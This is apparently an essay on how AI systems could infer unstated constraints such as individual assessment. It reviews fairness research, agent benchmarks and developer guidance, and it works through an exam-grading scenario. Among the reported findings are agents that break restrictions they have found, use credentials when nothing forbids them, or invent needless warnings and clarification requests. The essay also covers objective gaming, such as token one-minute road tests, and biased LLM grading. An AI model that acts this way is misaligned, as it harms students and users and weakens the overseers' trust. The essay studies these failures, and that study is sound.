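Officials may help one family before another because they care more about that family or because they think it will benefit more. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, tried to separate these two reasons using data from PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households about 197 pesos a month if they saw a doctor regularly or sent their children to school. In an evaluation of 506 villages, officials started the programme in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and in the rest in 2000, so the researchers could estimate how much different kinds of household gained. They then assumed that officials ranked households by gain multiplied by a weight, which represents how much officials cared about each household, and looked for the weights that best explained the actual ranking.

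The programme ranked indigenous households 47% higher than otherwise similar ones. But these households gained so much more from the money that weighting everyone's gains equally would have ranked them higher still. The ranking therefore implies a weight 11.7% lower for indigenous households, as if a gain of 100 to one of them counted the same as a gain of 88 to another household. The implied weights were higher for poorer, larger and less educated households. A survey of 315 Mexican residents produced broadly similar weights, though with wide margins of error.

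The method assumes that officials knew how much each household would gain. If officials believed that indigenous households gained no more than others, they may have cared about indigenous households as much as others, or more. They may not have considered gains at all. They first classified households as poor or not by income, then built a score to approximate that classification using facts such as housing materials and occupation. The 11.7% may therefore not reflect any official's attitude. Björkegren and colleagues allow for this possibility, and claim only that their weights are consistent with the policy.

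When officials select people by risk, their reasons are similarly hard to infer. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found in simulations that choosing the people expected to benefit most usually does more good than choosing those at highest risk, unless policymakers have an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people regardless of benefit. Officials who select by risk may have that preference, but they may also assume that high-risk people benefit most, or have too little data to estimate who benefits.

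PROGRESA's weights couldn't show a wish for individual assessment, because Björkegren and colleagues included consumption, children's sick days and school attendance as outcomes, and their method gives no value to anything left out. It would produce the same weights for a programme that visited every family and one that used a formula, if both ranked families the same way. An analyst could add home visits to the outcomes, but would then need data from a programme that visited some families and not others.

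### A constraint that everyone shares

One agency's choices reflect both its goals and its constraints. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) tried to separate the two by comparing the preferences of many people with different goals, reasoning that whatever they all avoid is probably a constraint. The data are pairs of behaviours, each labelled with the one a user prefers. They assume every user subtracts the same large penalty K for each unsafe step.

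Suppose a behaviour has ten steps, each worth between −1 and 1 to a user before safety is counted, and an unsafe behaviour loses at least K points. A safe behaviour then scores at least −10, and an unsafe one at most 10 − K. If K is above 20, every user prefers every safe behaviour to every unsafe one, and Lin and Brown proved that a model trained on unlimited comparisons will also rank every safe behaviour above every unsafe one.

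The model also learns the users' goals. Once one type of user supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model ranks everything as that type would. To address this, Lin and Brown's method learns a set of skills, each suited to one type of user, and a program combines them for a new task. Since no user likes unsafe behaviour, the skills should all be safe.

They tested this in six simulated robot environments, scoring unsafe behaviour on a scale where a program that pursued only its task scored 1.00. The two versions of their method averaged 0.02 and 0.03, and earned 92–93% of the reward of a program that was given the safety rule. Adding the learned preferences to the task with equal weight gave a score of 0.05 and 82% of the reward. In a small test modelled on choosing between chatbot answers, their method reduced the score for harmful answers from 0.24 to zero, but the task reward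 fell from 0.95 to 0.75.

The users in the robot tests were simulated, and all had the same safety rule. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the preferences at random, the robots became less safe. Real people may not share a rule about individual assessment. In Longoni and colleagues' medical experiments, perhaps 28% of participants preferred the machine when accuracy and price were the same. If only some people object to forecasts, the proof no longer applies, and the model may follow whichever group answered most often. For welfare decisions, that group would probably be people who have never claimed benefits.

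The method also keeps whatever the crowd shares, so if everyone had the same prejudice or unfounded distrust of forecasts, it would look exactly like a constraint.

### Labels for facts and labels for violations

Developers could instead ask people to label past decisions as acceptable or not. The wording of the question matters a lot. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, made up a dress code, a school-meals policy, a pet policy for a block of flats, and rules for online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, the researchers showed people 2,000 pictures or texts. One group said only whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if any was. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people in each group labelled each item.

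The two questions should logically give the same answers, but people found fewer violations when asked about the rule directly. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. Telling the first group what the labels were about, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the gap. Models trained on the factual labels found more violations than people did. Their accuracy fell by as much as if 20–40% of the training labels had been randomly corrupted.

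Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgement could harm someone. If so, the factual labels don't record how much weight people put on avoiding a wrongful accusation. Similarly, a driving examiner might agree that a candidate braked late but not want to fail her for it.

The same could happen with a constraint on forecasts. Suppose developers ask officials whether anyone read each applicant's file, then mark a decision as unacceptable whenever no one did. If asked directly whether those decisions were acceptable, officials might accept some of them, such as obvious approvals, in which case the system would have learned too strict a rule. Asking directly is better only if people's immediate judgements are the right standard, and the study's labellers were online workers with no stake in the result.

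### Estimating what people deserved

In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) make the most direct attempt to put desert into a statistical model. They assume that recorded decisions are partly biased, so a model that copies them will be biased too. They therefore introduce a *latent* (unobserved) variable for the decision each person deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities.

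To estimate it, they need assumptions about how the recorded decisions went wrong. In hiring, these would be:

- Black and white applicants with the same relevant characteristics are equally likely to deserve a call from the employer.
- Errors go only one way for each group, so no Black applicant gets an undeserved call and no white applicant misses a deserved one.
- An *auxiliary variable*, such as the quality of the CV, helps predict who deserves a call but doesn't affect how often employers discriminate.

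The table gives an invented example.

| Per 100 applicants | Weak CV | Strong CV |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants called | 15 | 30 |
| White applicants called | 28 | 46 |
| Applicants who deserved a call | 20 | 40 |

The records contain only the first two rows. Under the three assumptions, the values in the third row are the only ones that fit those records. Employers ignore a quarter of the Black applicants who deserve a call, so 20 becomes 15 and 40 becomes 30. They also call a tenth of the white applicants who don't deserve one, which adds 8 to the 20 and 6 to the 40.

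The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If employers could discriminate more against applicants with weak CVs, the same records could also fit a case in which white applicants got exactly the calls they deserved, 28 in every 100 for those with weak CVs and 46 in every 100 for those with strong ones. Employers would then have ignored 46% of deserving Black applicants with weak CVs and 35% of those with strong ones.

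Zhang and colleagues applied their model to a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with 4,870 fictitious CVs, to which they had randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The auxiliary variable was whether Bertrand and Mullainathan had made the CV high or low quality. The model estimates that 78 of the decisions, about 1.6%, differed from what the applicant deserved. Most of these errors were discrimination against Black applicants, especially for jobs as sales representatives. An ordinary model trained on the employers' decisions would reject 65% of the applicants with Black-sounding names whom the new model would call back.

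Nobody can check these results, because nobody knows which of the fictitious applicants deserved a call. In simulations, where the right answer was known, the model ranked a deserving person above an undeserving one about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary model. The figure was still 78% when Zhang and colleagues broke the second assumption by adding a 10% chance of errors in the other direction. However, the model's 95% confidence interval for the share of undeserved decisions then contained the true value only about 85% of the time.

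The model is meant to correct a wrong target, but it can still judge individuals by group data. For each applicant, it estimates what share of people with the same recorded characteristics deserve a call. If that share is 70% and the employer's cut-off is 75%, it rejects everyone with those characteristics, including the 70 in 100 who deserve a call. The licensing agency refused 40 safe drivers along with 60 dangerous ones in the same way, except that it was predicting how people would drive and the model predicts whether they deserve a call.

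Whether this is objectionable depends on the characteristics. If they were the applicant's answers on a test of the work, the model would resemble a program that marks essays. In the hiring data, they include facts about the applicant (education, experience and computer skills) but also facts about the job (its city and type).

The model also detects only unequal treatment of groups. Suppose an agency refused everyone from certain streets, whatever their race, and street was one of the model's relevant characteristics. The model would detect no unfairness, even if every candidate had wanted a road test.

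### Appeals, reversals and overrides

Appeals can add a lot because routine decisions only show what an institution does when nobody objects. Rulings on appeal often come with reasons, while many administrative bodies, as Balagopalan and colleagues point out, give none until someone challenges a decision. Appeals are most informative about λ when the reviewer's decision doesn't depend on the outcome. For example, if a tribunal kept ordering road tests for candidates who had been refused because of a forecast, even though nearly all of them then failed, accuracy would probably not be its reason.

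What a system infers also depends on whose decisions it learns from. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected averaged income as proof of a debt, but the department kept using it. A system would have inferred that averaging was acceptable from the department's decisions and unacceptable from the tribunals'. The British government's reversal over the 2020 grades is weaker evidence, because the new grades were also higher.

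Overrides are harder to interpret. An official who departs from a forecast may know something it leaves out, or she may be prejudiced. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied made worse decisions when they overruled the algorithm, partly because they gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. A system that inferred an unstated constraint from their overrides might learn to favor jailing people from other states.

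A lack of overrides is ambiguous too. PROGRESA's officials presented their lists of eligible households at village meetings, but only a few classifications changed as a result. The villagers may have been satisfied with the lists, or reluctant to argue with officials about their neighbours.

Appeals also give a distorted picture of who is wronged. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses licences to 50 people in each of two districts. In one district 20% appeal, and in the other, where fewer people can afford a lawyer, 4% do. If every appeal succeeds, the records show 10 mistakes in the first district and 2 in the second. A system that learned from these records would infer that the agency is five times as likely to wrong people in the richer district. It would also infer that the agency's only mistakes are refusals, since hardly anybody appeals against a licence they shouldn't have got.

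An institution could reduce these distortions by having people review a random sample of decisions without seeing the forecast and give their reasons straight away. Balagopalan and colleagues similarly recommend collecting new judgements under conditions designed to limit bias, instead of relying on historical decisions. This costs more, and the reviewers may still share the biases of the officials they replace.

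### When the learned objective leaves something out

A system that misses the constraint may do more damage the better it is at optimising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that optimisation can drive any unmentioned attribute to its minimum, give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, diversity, and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to increase only the first two. The four attributes compete for limited attention, which the example represents by capping the sum of their squares at 100. Their total is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. A system that optimises only the first two takes each to about 7.1, and if the other two fall to zero, the total is about 14.

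They also proved that the loss can grow without limit if an attribute can fall far enough and gains elsewhere can't make up for it. In the licensing example, the number of road tests can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited unless the constraint is a hard one.

When the evidence is ambiguous, a system should consider the size of the possible loss. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to the agency having only distrusted the forecast (λ = 0) and a 50% probability to λ being 0.05. It is also confident that the forecast makes 80 errors. Abolishing the road test would prevent 20 errors but cause a loss equivalent to 25 errors on average (half of 1,000 × 0.05), so the system should keep the test or ask.

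As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people change the objective at regular intervals as they see its effects. They showed that, at least in theory, this can make people better off even if the system is as unhelpful as its instructions allow. In practice, somebody has to notice what the objective is missing and be able to change it.

Adding the missing attribute isn't always enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) mention Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only objectives that leave something out. Cross and colleagues prove that an objective can depend on everything people care about and still lead to disaster. In one of their examples, a system controls two railway switches, which have four combined positions. Its objective gives three of these the same value people do, but gives the highest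 value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. The example shows that such an objective is possible, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

A learned penalty for missing assessments could fail in a similar way. It might match every past decision because the agency's road tests always lasted most of an hour. The easiest way for a system to avoid the penalty could then be to give every candidate a one-minute drive around the car park and decide by forecast as before. Cross and colleagues think designers should limit how hard a system optimises, for example by having it pick from a range of good options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

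## Language models and constraints nobody stated

Records of an agency's behaviour aren't enough to show what it wanted, but a language model has also been trained on laws, judgments, marking guides, complaints and many arguments about fairness. When someone asks it for exam grades, it can draw on what people have written about the purpose of grades.

A stated purpose narrows what a decision should depend on. If a school's handbook describes a grade as a record of what the student has shown in the subject, other students' results are a poor basis for it. Sometimes the constraint is already in the law, as with California's SB 1120 on health insurance, and the model only has to look it up. Precedents show what happened when somebody tried the same thing. The remaining constraints come from what people normally take for granted. A head of department who asks a colleague to finish the grades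 by Friday assumes that the colleague will read the students' work, and wouldn't think to say so.

### Filling the gaps in a contract

Lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that nobody can write a contract that covers everything. People can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and some conditions are hard to describe or verify. If a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas, neither side expects him to pay for rotten ones, although the contract doesn't mention rot.

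Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A human worker with the same instructions would walk round it. She knows that courts and customs add *implied terms* to her contract, and that if she broke the vase she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

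Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can consult a community's norms and institutions, as the worker does, instead of relying on a fixed list of such terms. They reject a fixed list because the right answer changes with the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, the vase doesn't matter. Such machines were a distant prospect in 2018, but today's language models can at least read the relevant laws and customs.

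They also draw a lesson from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who argued that it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores, because rewarding what is easy to measure takes effort away from what is hard to measure. Similarly, an exam board that can measure accuracy, but not whether each student was properly assessed, might do better not to demand maximum accuracy.

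The comparison with contracts is weaker for people who aren't parties to the agreement. The vase presumably belongs to the person who hired the worker, so both of them have a reason to protect it. When a school tells an AI system to produce grades, students may lose out even though they have no part in the exchange. An AI system also usually hears from only one side, whereas a court hears from both before it fills a gap in a contract.

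### Constraints an agent could find by looking

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether AI agents notice requirements that users leave out. Its 205 scenarios take place on an iPhone that a language model simulates according to fixed rules. The user's request is simple, but doing it properly depends on something the agent can discover by exploring the phone. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios and an average of 72.7% of the requirements per scenario.

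Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence*, an online table of results, describes a user who wants to delete old interview recordings. Four recordings are past the 90-day limit, but two are attached to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. Gemini 3 Flash checked the reminders and kept those two. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had much better overall scores, deleted all four. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate in the table, 53.2%. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower, at 45.9%, as did GPT-5.4 Pro, at 43.9%. The margins of error are nearly seven points either way, so the order is uncertain, but newer models were not clearly better.

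Sirdeshmukh and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that benefits if developers believe their models need more human guidance. They kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so 48.3% isn't the success rate to expect in ordinary use. The scenarios fall into four categories: unstated goals, irreversible harm, privacy and accessibility. None of these concerns how to judge a person.

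*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 110 office tasks. One task is to book a meeting about putting an employee on a formal improvement plan. The agent should book it without revealing the reason on a calendar that the whole company can see. Each model tried every task five times, and the table shows how many tasks it handled unsafely at least once.

| Source of the constraint | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
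|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in the company's records | 61 | 21 | 39 | 47 | 54 |
| Implied by the records | 23 | 5 | 13 | 14 | 20 |
| Social norms | 26 | 4 | 17 | 23 | 26 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro broke an unwritten social norm in every task that depended on one. GPT-6 Astra broke such norms in only 15% of those tasks, but it broke written restrictions in 34% of the tasks that had them. In most of those cases, it had found the restriction before breaking it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents can identify when not to act, distinguishes failing to recognise a constraint from recognising it and not complying. A model that can explain why grades should reflect students' own work may still assign them on some other basis.

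These figures also overstate how often models fail in normal work, because Li, Luu and colleagues selected tasks that an earlier OpenAI model usually got wrong.

### When agents ask

An agent that is unsure about a constraint can ask, but agents rarely ask when they could finish the job without an answer. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred one part of the instructions at a time. They tested five models in four software set-ups, for a total of 20,160 runs.

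| Instructions | Agent asked a question | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

The 4.7% figure is partly unfair to the agents, since nobody had told them the rules, but some of the rules were guessable. In one task, agents opened a file of administrator credentials once the instructions no longer prohibited it.

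An agent that is missing a constraint can usually keep working, unlike one that is missing a goal. Given a table of past results and an order to maximise accuracy, it can produce grades, and nothing prompts it to check whether it should.

Models also differ in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports a test of 100 incomplete office tasks per model, in which GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through the session, so a grading agent might already have built its model by then.

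Training can make a model's questions more useful. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model that matched GPT-5's success rate on incomplete programming tasks while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. It learned to ask questions that the user could answer and whose answers affected the task. A headteacher can probably explain what a set of grades is for, but not how many grading errors would be as bad as one missing assessment.

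### Guessing the wish behind the words

Some researchers train models to infer what people want from what they say. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who dislikes sharing her live location but wants to keep her family updated. An app that sends her location whenever she arrives somewhere matches what she said, but probably not her wish for privacy. The paper's new training method raised a small model's score for following such preferences from 23.0% to 84.7%. Ordinary training on the same examples reached 83.3%, so most of the gain came from the examples. Language models had generated and marked those examples, so the trained model may have learned another model's predictions of what people want.

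*AURA* (2026) tested agents on 100 questions with a hidden purpose. For instance, someone who asks where a colleague is may want to know whether the colleague is free. On a scale from 0 to 1, literal answers scored 0.22 for meeting the hidden need, an agent that could look things up scored 0.73, and one that also tried to infer the person's intention scored 0.80. Without worked examples, the last agent's advantage almost disappeared.

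A generally capable model may still fail to infer what users leave unstated. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on needs that users had implied. Scores on six standard benchmarks poorly predicted whether a model would offer something useful after finishing the task.

### What developers tell their models

The companies that make these models publish documents on how the models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) warns of an assistant that deletes every file when a user asks it to "clean up my desktop". OpenAI wants assistants to consider which actions depend heavily on assumptions about what the user intends, and to ask questions where appropriate. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists two headings from an earlier version, "Highlight possible misalignments" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying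 questions when appropriate". Both were guidelines, which users can override. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This might matter if a school wrongly told an agent that the regulator had approved its plan.

OpenAI is reluctant to let models choose which instructions to follow based on the company's view of what is good for society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this would make the company a judge of morality "at a very broad level". This is a reason for an agent to object but leave the decision to someone else.

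*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says Claude should attend to unstated standards and underlying goals as well as literal instructions. It also says Claude should point out when a plan seems mistaken but respect the decision of the person in charge, and should not harm third parties on that person's behalf. Respecting a school director's decision can therefore conflict with avoiding harm to students.

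### An agent asked for final grades

Suppose the director of a group of schools tells an agent to assign this year's 1,000 final grades using the last three years of school results, and to make them as accurate as possible. The agent can read the schools' shared files. Several cues suggest that the grades should record each student's own work:

- A *final* grade goes on a certificate with the student's name on it, unlike a forecast for planning.
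- The three years of results belong to earlier students, and nothing in them describes what this year's students have done.
- The handbook lets students ask for a second marking, which is impossible if nobody has marked anything.
- Another folder contains this year's coursework, which the schools presumably collected for a reason.
- England tried something similar in 2020 and withdrew the grades within days, and Norway's data protection authority objected to the use of earlier students' results.

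Other evidence could suggest that a forecast is appropriate. An email might show that the director only wants to estimate how many students will need places on next year's courses, and wrote "final grades" carelessly. Or the government may have cancelled exams and ordered schools to use a forecast.

The agent could respond in at least four ways.

| Response | If grades should record students' own work | If the director only wants planning figures |
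|---|---|---|
| Comply | Students get grades that their work could not have changed | The director gets what she wanted |
| Refuse | The agent does no harm but offers no alternative | The director loses a harmless forecast |
| Ask | The director can correct the instruction | A short delay |
| Build the forecast, flag the conflict and propose an assessment | The director can compare both options, but may publish the forecast anyway | The director gets the forecast and an unnecessary warning |

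Asking is worthwhile even if the agent thinks the constraint probably doesn't exist. Suppose the forecast would get 400 grades wrong and marking the coursework would get 450 wrong. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that people care only about errors, and a 10% chance that λ, the number of errors one missing assessment is worth, is 0.2. With 1,000 missing assessments, using the forecast is as bad as 400 + 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 420 errors on average. With a reliable answer, the agent could choose the better method in either case, for an average of 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 450 = 405. Asking therefore saves the equivalent of 15 errors on average, which surely outweighs the trouble of a short message to the director.

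If nobody answers in time, the fourth response is better than complying or refusing. The agent should keep the forecast out of the official records, because a draft that looks like a list of grades is easy to publish when a deadline arrives. It should also give a specific warning. Telling the director that no student could have earned a better grade by doing better coursework is more useful than saying "This raises fairness concerns."

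The proposed assessment could still use the forecast. Teachers would mark the coursework, and the agent would compare each class's grades with the forecast. If a class's grades were far higher, an outside examiner would re-mark a sample, and a grade would change only if the work justified it.

Refusal becomes more reasonable if the director insists on publishing the forecast as though teachers had marked the students' work, because that would deceive the students and any university that relied on the grades.

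### Whose expectations, and which ones?

An agent that looks for unstated constraints can easily mistake the majority's opinion for that of the people affected. Most of what people write about welfare, for example, probably comes from people who don't claim it, and Dong and colleagues found that non-claimants overestimate how willing claimants are to let AI decide. The benchmarks have a related weakness. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if its reviewers all agreed on it, and most reviewers of Li, Luu and colleagues' office tasks were researchers and engineers working in the United States. Requiring unanimity makes test questions fair, but it excludes constraints that people disagree about, such as the need for individual assessment.

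An agent can also invent constraints that nobody holds. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) reports that a model looking for requirements in business meetings found every explicit one, but 27% of the requirements it listed as explicit were mistakes. When people ended a sentence with "right?", it sometimes inferred that they wanted to automate a task that was already automatic. *AgentAbstain* describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 asked for clarification it didn't need. A school would soon stop using an agent that objected to every forecast, even one of how many laboratory places next year's chemistry students will need.

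Many tests wouldn't detect this fault. *Keep It InMind* (2026), which tests whether agents connect a new request with relevant facts they have stored, rewards them for giving a warning when one is needed. According to its limitations section, an agent could warn people far too often without losing points. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar point about implied terms, which include only reasonable obligations. The worker has to avoid the vase, but she doesn't have to finish the job if her employer locks her out.

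The opposite mistake is to defer too readily to whoever gives the instruction. In half of its failures in the office tasks, GPT-6 Astra had found a written restriction and broken it anyway. Asking questions doesn't fully solve this problem, because the agent normally asks the person who gave the instruction. The director can explain what she meant by "final grades", but she can't speak for a student who would rather be judged on coursework. If the agent can't consult students, it could at least tell the director that it is guessing their views, and suggest that she ask some of them before the grades go out.

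### Grading the work or the writer

A model may choose a method that respects the constraint and still break it while marking. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a survey of language models in education, describes an experiment in which a researcher named Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical pieces of writing with different descriptions of the student. The scores changed with the student's race, social class and type of school. Since the writing was the same, the differences must have come from what the model associated with such students, so it was using group prediction in what looked like individual assessment.

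Removing the descriptions may not be enough. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could often infer from an essay whether the writer was a native English speaker, and was right 75–87% of the time when it gave a guess. For some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had identified them correctly. This doesn't prove that recognising them caused the larger errors, because essays with more signs of a foreign first language may also be harder to score.

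*Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that when a language model graded several submissions in one session, the earlier ones affected later grades. It recommends marking each submission in a separate session, which is easy to do. The problem resembles the one in Ofqual's class of 27, where a student's grade depended partly on her classmates.

Hiring tests show that averages can hide bias. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) used profiles from a European marketplace for freelancers. It found little average discrimination against minorities, but signs of productivity carried different weight depending on the candidate's group, so two candidates might get different credit for the same qualification. Bias also does not always fall on the groups that have traditionally faced it, as the title of *White Men Without Degrees Receive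 the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) indicates.

Being assessed by a different model may not help a rejected candidate. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) counts someone as systemically excluded if at least nine of ten models give them less than a 50% chance of a callback. It finds that the models share biases, so some groups are excluded this way more often than others. The problem that Cen and Raghavan saw in employers sharing one program can therefore arise even when employers use different programs.

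### How to test for this constraint

No published study seems to have tested whether a model can infer that a decision should rest on a person's own work. Researchers could adapt the grading example to test this by giving all the agents the same folder of past results, coursework and school rules, then asking half to assign final grades and the other half to forecast demand for next year's courses.

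The second half is needed to detect invented constraints. Suppose one model flags the use of past results as a problem in 90% of the grading tasks and 80% of the planning tasks, while another does so in 70% and 5%. The first correctly flags more tasks, but the second is much better at distinguishing tasks where the constraint applies from tasks where it doesn't.

Researchers should also vary the forecast's accuracy, as in the survey design described earlier, to see whether a model still objects to a perfect forecast. They should record what each agent does separately from what it writes, because Zhang and Coston found that models often mentioned a problem in their predictions without fixing it in the code. They should put the same cases to students, teachers and university admissions staff, and report each group's answers separately, to find out whose expectations the model has learned.

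A last part of the test could check whether a school's name affects the model's marking. Researchers would give the model identical coursework under different schools' names, each time in a new session, and see whether the grades varied more than when it marked the same work twice under one name.
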